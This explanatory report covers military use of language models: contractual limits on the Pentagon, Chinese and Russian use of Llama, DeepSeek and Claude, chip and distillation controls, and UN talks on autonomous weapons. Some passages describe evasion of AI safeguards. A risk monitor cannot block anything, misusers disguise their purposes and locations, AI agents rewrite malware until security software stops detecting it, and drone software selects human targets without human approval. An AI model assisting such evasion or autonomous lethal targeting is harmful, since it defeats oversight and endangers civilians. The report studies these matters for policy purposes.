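Anthropic probably could not have detected a breach of its limits on military use by itself. Lin confirmed that the company could not see the department's prompts, and found that those limits were purely contractual. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

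The analyst with the million phone records could therefore have broken the contract, and the company might never have known. To learn of the breach, it would have had to rely on a whistleblower, a partner such as Palantir, or a newspaper, as Microsoft did in the Israeli case.

A limit that the company cannot enforce gives it little power to veto military operations and gives citizens little protection, which weakens both sides' arguments. The Pentagon can fairly say that it takes contracts seriously and would have felt bound by the clause anyway. If so, the clause would have worked mainly through the department's own lawyers, who might have stopped the analyst before the search.

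OpenAI may be able to see more, because its models run in the cloud with its own filters and staff who have security clearances. It has not said publicly which prompts those employees can read on classified networks, or whether they may report a suspected breach to anyone outside. A better arrangement would let an inspector with a clearance check samples of the logs against the contract and tell the company whether there had been a breach, without revealing the operation. The Pentagon's inspector general could do this, though the inspector would need some independence from the people under review.

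### Leaving it to Congress

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, argued in the online journal Lawfare that Congress, rather than the Pentagon or a company, should set the rules. A statute would apply to every supplier, including those that accept any lawful use, and to models the military builds itself. It would not depend on the views of one chief executive, and no company would lose business by following it. It would also address the Pentagon's best argument, that elected officials should make these decisions, because legislators are elected.

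Congress has been slow, however. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it. The surveillance limits in this year's Senate defence bill are still proposals. The Pentagon can keep using a model while legislators debate, so a company that waits for them to act will be supplying the model in the meantime.

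A company's refusal can fill part of this gap. It makes a disputed use public and can improve the terms that competitors accept, as may have happened with OpenAI's amendment. But it cannot replace a law, because the government needs only one willing supplier to get around it. For purchased data, Congress could settle much of the dispute by requiring a warrant before an agency searches Americans' location histories, regardless of who sold them or which model is used. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the analyst's warrantless search.

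## Can a widely available model be kept from hostile armed forces?

Contracts and national laws bind the Pentagon and its suppliers, but not a foreign army that gets hold of the same model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it onto a closed network, and the developer cannot take it back.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers has more control over who uses it, because every user needs an account. But a user in Moscow can connect through a rented server in Singapore and appear to be a customer there. The purpose of the requests may also be hard to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, ask for quotes and draft tender documents. Each request looked like ordinary office work. The manager stated the aim of getting round European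 export controls only in briefings to a director.

### China: papers, tenders and use

The best-known early case is ChatBIT, which researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences, part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Cheung (2024) explains in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that they adapted it for military dialogue and for intelligence work with public sources. In their tests it beat Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama. For example, it correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which Vicuna got wrong. Cheung calls ChatBIT powerful, which seems generous, since both models were small even then and describing a laboratory is much easier than planning an attack. The researchers considered it ready for deployment, but there is no public evidence that the PLA deployed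 it.

Other Llama projects stayed in simulation. Engineers at the state aviation group AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming radar, and their program's score rose by 25% to 31%. A simulation's designers decide what earns points, so the gain may not carry over to a real radar.

By 2025 Chinese models had become more prominent in the PLA's plans. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from a six-month period. This was a tiny share, since the PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight-path analysis, and a procurement notice for its use in commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. IANS's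 *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two US House committees found a request for a DeepSeek-based training range for hackers, but did not identify a live operation that used the model.

A tender shows what a unit wants, and a contract shows that a supplier has agreed to provide it. Cheung and Lau report that private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle in February 2025, but the launch does not show that troops have the vehicle. Even a delivered product may not work well enough to use. PLA specialists have complained that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

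The clearest evidence of actual use emerged by accident because, according to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the PLA, had loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. In another case, a researcher linked to the Academy of Military Sciences used Claude to write software that ranks air defences for jamming or attack. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic does not report that any unit has used this software.

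None of this shows a Chinese commander relying on a language model in combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no recent campaign to examine.

### Russia: drone software and espionage

Tucker (2026) warns in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* that the Trump administration is not acting on the alarm AI companies have raised. The article appeared in Defense One a day after Anthropic published its report. Anthropic attributes the drone project it found to a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, although the article's title suggests a state programme. The team claimed to have received money from the defence ministry and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this.

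The team began in May 2026 and used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones. A small language model on each drone was meant to choose between attacking, observing and returning. The software could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The team trained its image recognition on Ukrainian combat footage, tested the system in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report any flight or strike.

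The evidence that Russian spies use language models is stronger. Anthropic links one group of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude for planning, reconnaissance and live operations, and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The hackers also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system.

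Most of the known AI in Russian weapons differs from language models. The V2U drone navigates and identifies targets by computer vision, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that on 6 July a drone that had lost contact with its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A drone can do that without a language model. An analyst quoted in Sputnik's *Russian Military’s AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO’s Experiments* (2026) says that Russia has partly deployed an automated command system. Sputnik is state media, and the analyst does not say that the system uses a language model.

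### What each control can stop

| How an army gets a model | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads an open-weight model | ChatBIT, built on Llama | Licence terms |
| Uses a disguised account | The Russian drone software | Customer checks and bans |
| Takes a domestic model trained on foreign chips | DeepSeek in PLA tenders | Chip export rules |
| Trains its own model on a foreign model's answers | A PLA unit's tool for summarising code | Action against distillation |

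Llama's licence prohibited military use when researchers from China's People's Liberation Army adapted the model. Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers". They can still influence a company that has American assets and fears a lawsuit, but Meta has no practical way to sue a Chinese military academy or inspect its computers.

**Customer checks and bans.** Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Russia, can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and bans those who fail. Banned users keep what they have already made with Claude's help. The Russian team had saved its code in its own files, and a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guided rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. A banned user may also have another model, as the researcher with the Taiwan scenario did on an internal network. Some banned users regain access to Claude.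 In one case outside the weapons field, the operator of a platform for virologists did so within days.

Accounts may help mainly by letting a company see what users are doing. Within hours of an apparently failed rocket test, the Yemeni group returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong, so Anthropic learned of the test. If the group had used a downloaded model, the model's developer would not have learned of it. However, Anthropic can report only the cases it detects, and nobody knows how many it misses.

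The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These rules affect training a model much more than using one. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen restricted Nvidia H100 chips to work with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a smaller Alibaba model. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes and just fits in the memory of two H100s. Sixteen chips are much easier to smuggle than the tens of thousands that a leading developer needs for training.

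McFaul and Bresnick therefore make a stronger argument for restricting the companies that develop the models. The PLA gets its models from commercial laboratories, so anything that slows those laboratories also slows the PLA. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. McFaul and Bresnick respond that the PLA keeps requesting them in its tenders. They acknowledge, however, that many tenders require domestic technology and that tenders cannot show how many American chips the PLA uses.

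Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres without importing them. A US rule of November 2026 targets this remote access. If it stops Chinese developers from renting these chips, it could delay their future models, but it would not affect finished models or chips already in China.

Chip controls have limited Russia's access to hardware but have not cut it off. World Finance's *Russia’s other AI war* reports that Russia relies on smuggled or Chinese-sourced parts for its more sophisticated systems. Világgazdaság's *Oroszország kavarja a botrányt a kiberháborúban, de már látszik a gyenge pontja* (2026) reports that Sberbank, which develops the GigaChat model, wants Chinese chips because sanctions limit its access to better ones. Chinese technology companies are competing for the same chips.

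**Action against distillation.** Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a common technique, but doing it without permission is disputed. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one paper, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise computer code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model for use inside military networks.

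Commercial distillation is far larger. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic now gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes the answers less useful for training, and it blocks requests that look like extraction. Such defences can work, as when Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model. But Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which it considered less well protected, so one company's defences may simply shift the copying to other models. A military laboratory that needs a modest number of code summaries is also much harder to spot than Alibaba.

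China rejects the American accusations, and Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its logs. Distilled models acquire only some of the original model's abilities, according to experts cited in Головне в Україні's *Китайські військові використовували моделі OpenAI та Anthropic для розвитку оборонного ШІ*. The original's safeguards do not carry over.

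### Are the controls aimed at the right danger?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policy on AI proliferation focused on hypothetical weapons. Officials worried mainly that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level almost no model had reached. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf and colleagues cite Gospel and Lavender as warnings, while acknowledging that neither is a general-purpose model.

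Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about personal data. Developers train commercial models partly on information about real people, and attackers can recover some of it just by asking the model questions. An enemy could use such a model to find or profile people. The researchers want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training, and say it may be necessary to keep military AI separate from commercial models.

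Later events support their warning about surveillance better than their remedy. Besides the camera footage from Chengdu, Anthropic found that an Iran-linked user had used Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces, including a list of personnel taken from the captions of public photographs. In both cases the personal data came from files or websites, not from the model's training data, so removing it from the training data would not have prevented either. CNA's *Russian team ‘misused’ Claude AI to train a killer drone* raises a similar problem with war footage: civilians may publish it as evidence of crimes, and weapons developers may then collect it.

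Withholding a model's parameters offers some protection, because the company can cut off a user by closing their account, which doesn't work once the user has downloaded the parameters. Khlaaf and colleagues also doubt that withholding them helps, arguing that attackers can extract them through ordinary access, but known attacks on commercial models have recovered only a small part of the parameters.

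*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticises the belief that a model's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Ukraine's drones use models with only millions of parameters, on chips about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset, is used to train software that finds the radars and missile launchers on American destroyers. Limits on large language models would not affect the drones or the dataset.

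They also argue that a limit on computing power is easy to bargain away if nobody has defined the harm it should prevent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to chips and models. Within four months the department said it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and diplomatic relations. In December the administration allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

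Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by effects. An AI system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it had the immediate ability to do so. Independent testers would measure such abilities, for example how well a program recognises targets when its sensors are damaged. Officials would then use the results to set chip limits. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge that developers could tune their systems to the tests, and do not claim that computing power is irrelevant.

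Their definition suits a program that only spots warships better than it suits a general-purpose model. They would exempt large models with no credible scenario for misuse, but after the cases Anthropic found, few leading models would qualify for that exemption. Those cases also blur the line between large and small systems, because the Russian team used a large language model to build software for small drones. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said models were not as good at improving drone or missile software a year earlier.

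### The case for open-weight models

Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's Nick Clegg argued the world would settle on an open standard for AI, and that it should be American because otherwise it would be Chinese. Reuters had revealed ChatBIT only days earlier.

Allies have a more practical reason to want open models. A government that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep using it even if the supplier, or the supplier's government, cuts off access. But a hostile army gains the same independence, and Chinese writers praise DeepSeek for giving their country "algorithmic sovereignty". An ally can also get much of this independence from a closed model if a company installs it on the ally's servers under a contract that guarantees continued use.

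Open models also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can test the exact parameters an army started from, repeat the tests after an accident and look for hidden behaviour. With a closed model, they depend on whatever access the developer allows. But an army that trains an open model further on secret data ends up with a different model, which outsiders cannot examine. Enemies can also study the original, and some PLA analysts worry that the openness of DeepSeek's software could help adversaries manipulate it.

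How much a released model helps a hostile army depends on what that army already has. The PLA can download DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, so withholding an American model of similar ability would deny it little, while allies and researchers would lose a useful tool. If the American model were much better at finding software flaws or guiding missiles, publishing it could give the PLA an ability it could not easily get elsewhere, and the developer could not take the model back. A developer could test for such abilities before publication and, if it finds them, wait until comparable models are available.

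## What have states agreed internationally?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. States have endorsed several non-binding texts on it, and since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A treaty could bind rival armed forces at the same time, which neither an American statute nor a supplier's contract can do. But the Geneva talks concern weapons, and most military uses of language models fall outside that category.

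### A convention that works by consensus

The 1980 convention is a framework with separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Any rule that passes therefore has the support of the countries whose armies it is meant to restrain, but those countries have little reason to accept strict limits.

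The convention's 2021 Review Conference failed to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021) lists Australia, South Korea, India, Russia and Israel as opponents alongside Japan and the United States. In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the more modest task of formulating "elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus in September 2026.

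### What the experts agreed

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a late draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon, or several, joined with other technology into a working whole that "can identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in these tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person sets the parameters of its targets beforehand.

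An earlier draft had only "select and engage". Whether to add "identify" was one of the most debated questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Each added verb narrows the definition, because a system must be able to do everything listed to meet it. If "identify" is included, a government could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition because a person has to identify the target first.

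The final definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this on record on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a Patriot battery would meet the definition even in manual mode, because it can also fire by itself. He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the people planning the attack have picked out. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction.

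The December draft says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with international law. States should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack, the area and time in which it operates, and the number of attacks it can make by itself. They should also be able to deactivate it in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even "context-appropriate".

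By September, American and Turkish delegates were referring to "control and human judgment". If that is the exact wording, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Türkiye also said for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control.

The text lost other provisions in its last weeks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cuts that removed ethical considerations and all mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those four requirements would have mattered most for weapons that run on neural networks, whose decisions are hard to explain. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that the chair himself deleted a paragraph against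 making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law, because some delegations refused the word "shall" as too much like a treaty and he feared that "should" would weaken their existing duties.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations but found two serious gaps. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The second rule would rule out targeting a bus because it was carrying soldiers, since it may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon finds it.

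### The November 2026 conference

Before the Seventh Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, 163 states had voted in October for a resolution calling for such negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

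The committee's first resolution on these weapons, in 2023, received 164 votes, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The total has hardly changed, but the 2023 text mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, so states that voted for the later resolution supported a much stronger demand. The United States voted for the 2023 text. Neither resolution is binding.

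The proposal failed in Geneva, where one objection is enough to block it. Khaama Press names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. Early on 21 November, the parties instead agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

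The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". It is still a small step forward, because the experts were previously asked to write elements of an instrument and are now asked to write the instrument itself. But it is closer to the mandate of several years that the United States had requested in September than to what Austria wanted. Austria had warned that more deliberation without negotiations would not settle the open questions.

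China's position is less clear. In 2021 it said it did not oppose binding rules if states first agreed on definitions. The experts have now agreed on a definition, but in September China asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

Supporters of a treaty have other routes. Article 8 of the convention lets a majority of parties call a conference on a new protocol, and by September, 70 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations. But the article also requires them to adopt the protocol in the same way as the convention, which was by consensus. They could also negotiate outside the convention, as supporters of the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty did. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and India, which prefers further discussion, both warned in September against setting up parallel talks.

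### Which general-purpose models the elements would reach

A language model that selects and attacks targets as part of a weapon would fall within the definition. One example is the small model a Russian team wanted to put on each of its exploding drones. The more common uses of language models are harder to fit within that definition.

Software that recommends targets, as Maven does, falls outside the definition as long as it cannot carry out the attack itself. If someone connected it to a launcher so that it could fire without approval, the words "is capable of" would probably bring the combination within the definition, even if standing orders prohibited firing without approval. The elements could also affect recommendations indirectly. If a language model drafted the target profile for a loitering munition, the elements would apply to the munition, and its user would have to be able to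 anticipate its effects, which is difficult without checking the profile. If the same model recommended a target to a bomber crew, the elements would not apply at all.

Planning is similar. A model might propose that an autonomous weapon search 40 square kilometres for six hours. The commander would have to decide whether those limits keep the weapon's effects under control. If the plan uses only crewed aircraft, the elements require nothing, even if the staff barely understand how the model produced it.

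Intelligence summaries written by a model are even further from the definition of an autonomous weapon. If a model omits from its summary that a barracks is now a school, and a crew bombs the school, no autonomous weapon is involved. The December draft calls for states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. Much of the evidence for that bias comes from experiments in which people accepted a machine's advice but made the decision themselves.

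### Agreements on military AI as a whole

Broader texts do cover decision support, but none is binding. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. At the same summit the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published the final version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia.

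The declaration covers military uses of AI ranging from weapons to intelligence analysis and payroll software. Its supporters agree to test each system for well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, and train staff to recognise automation bias. They also agree to use methods and data that their own defence personnel can audit. A military staff that followed these practices might well discover that its model drops important notes from target files. But each government judges its own compliance and does not have to report to anyone.

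Support for such texts has since weakened. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", this time without China. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, Reuters reported. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Russia has endorsed none of the REAIM texts. Support may have dropped partly because the latest text was more specific than the earlier ones.

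The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. A second resolution passed a year later by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Israel and Burundi joining Russia and North Korea in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The second resolution arranged informal exchanges among states in Geneva.

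| Text | Decision support | Support | Major powers missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' elements, 2026 | Not covered | Consensus of the parties taking part | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Covered | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia |
| A Coruña principles, 2026 | Covered | 35 states | United States, China, Russia |
| General Assembly resolution on military AI, 2025 | Covered | 167 votes | United States and Russia voted against |

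None of the texts that cover decision support has the backing of the United States, Russia and China together.

The Red Cross also treats autonomous weapons and decision-support tools differently. It wants a treaty that bans some of the weapons, but for the tools it has mainly recommended safeguards in design and use. For example, users should know a tool's limits and have time to compare its output with other sources. This can slow an operation down, which is a problem for commanders who adopted the tool for its speed.

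### A treaty, soft norms or the law as it stands

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also sees military and humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The point about existing law has some force, because a deliberate attack on a school is unlawful even if software helped select the target, and a new treaty would not change that. India adds that rules should not stigmatise a technology that is still developing.

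But current law leaves much open to interpretation. It requires "feasible" precautions but does not specify whether an officer must open the documents behind a model's summary. Austria fears that every country will answer such questions in its own way. Supporters of new rules also point to gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people, not machines, as In den Bosch explained to Al-Monitor (2026). A precise rule, such as the one the Red Cross wants on military objectives by nature, could prevent a mistaken attack that courts would struggle to punish afterwards.

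The case for a treaty is strongest for that kind of rule, which soldiers can follow and outsiders can understand. A treaty is also harder to abandon than a declaration, but in 2025 five countries bordering Russia began to leave the landmine treaty because they wanted mines for their defence. A treaty without the main military powers might therefore mostly restrain countries that feel safe. Such a treaty could still make a weapon harder to sell or to use in joint operations.

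States can agree on soft norms faster than on treaties and extend them to new uses without ratification, but they can drop them just as easily. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, and within three years it had voted against one text on military AI and declined to sign another. Soft norms are still the most realistic option for intelligence summaries and planning, because a treaty would need a workable definition of decision support and no treaty talks on the subject have begun.

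### Why inspectors can count missiles but not models

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the SS-25, which was not banned but looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it by measuring the neutrons coming from it. Both sides accepted the result because it was a physical measurement that any expert could repeat.

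The only difference between a drone that needs an operator's permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a setting, which a technician can change as soon as an inspector leaves. A definition based on capability helps a little, because it would cover both drones if the setting is all that separates them. But the inspector would have to read the software to establish that, and an army that shows its software to a rival also shows the rival how to defeat it. Even reading the parameters would not be enough. Fujimoto and Benz explain that methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

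A language model used for target files is even harder to inspect, because the same model may also be used for administrative work such as writing award nominations, and a copy of it leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for limits on military AI and recommend confidence-building measures, in which states exchange information without accepting restrictions. In September, the United States and India proposed a similar voluntary exchange about how each state applies the law. These exchanges could reveal useful details, such as how long reviewers spend on a target. But each government chooses what to disclose, so a government that breaks the rules can omit its violations.

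Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann made a more demanding proposal in 2013. The armed force would keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and decided. It would put the record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and give only the code to an international body. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code, so the operation stays secret. If inspectors later demand the record, they compute its code again and compare it with the one submitted earlier. The two codes would differ if even one letter of the record had been changed.

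This would expose a record that someone altered after a strike, but not one that was false from the start. An operator who approves a target in two seconds without looking also leaves a valid record. The army could fail to register an attack, though a crater with no matching record would then be evidence against it. For decision support, the record would have to begin much earlier, with the documents and the model's answers.

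Investigators could also check the records behind suspicious strikes. For the school in Minab, hashed records could have shown whether a language model had handled the file, if the state had agreed to hand them over. A government that has just bombed a school has strong reasons to refuse, so a treaty would have to make disclosure compulsory and treat refusal itself as a violation. The states that blocked negotiations in November are unlikely to accept those terms.
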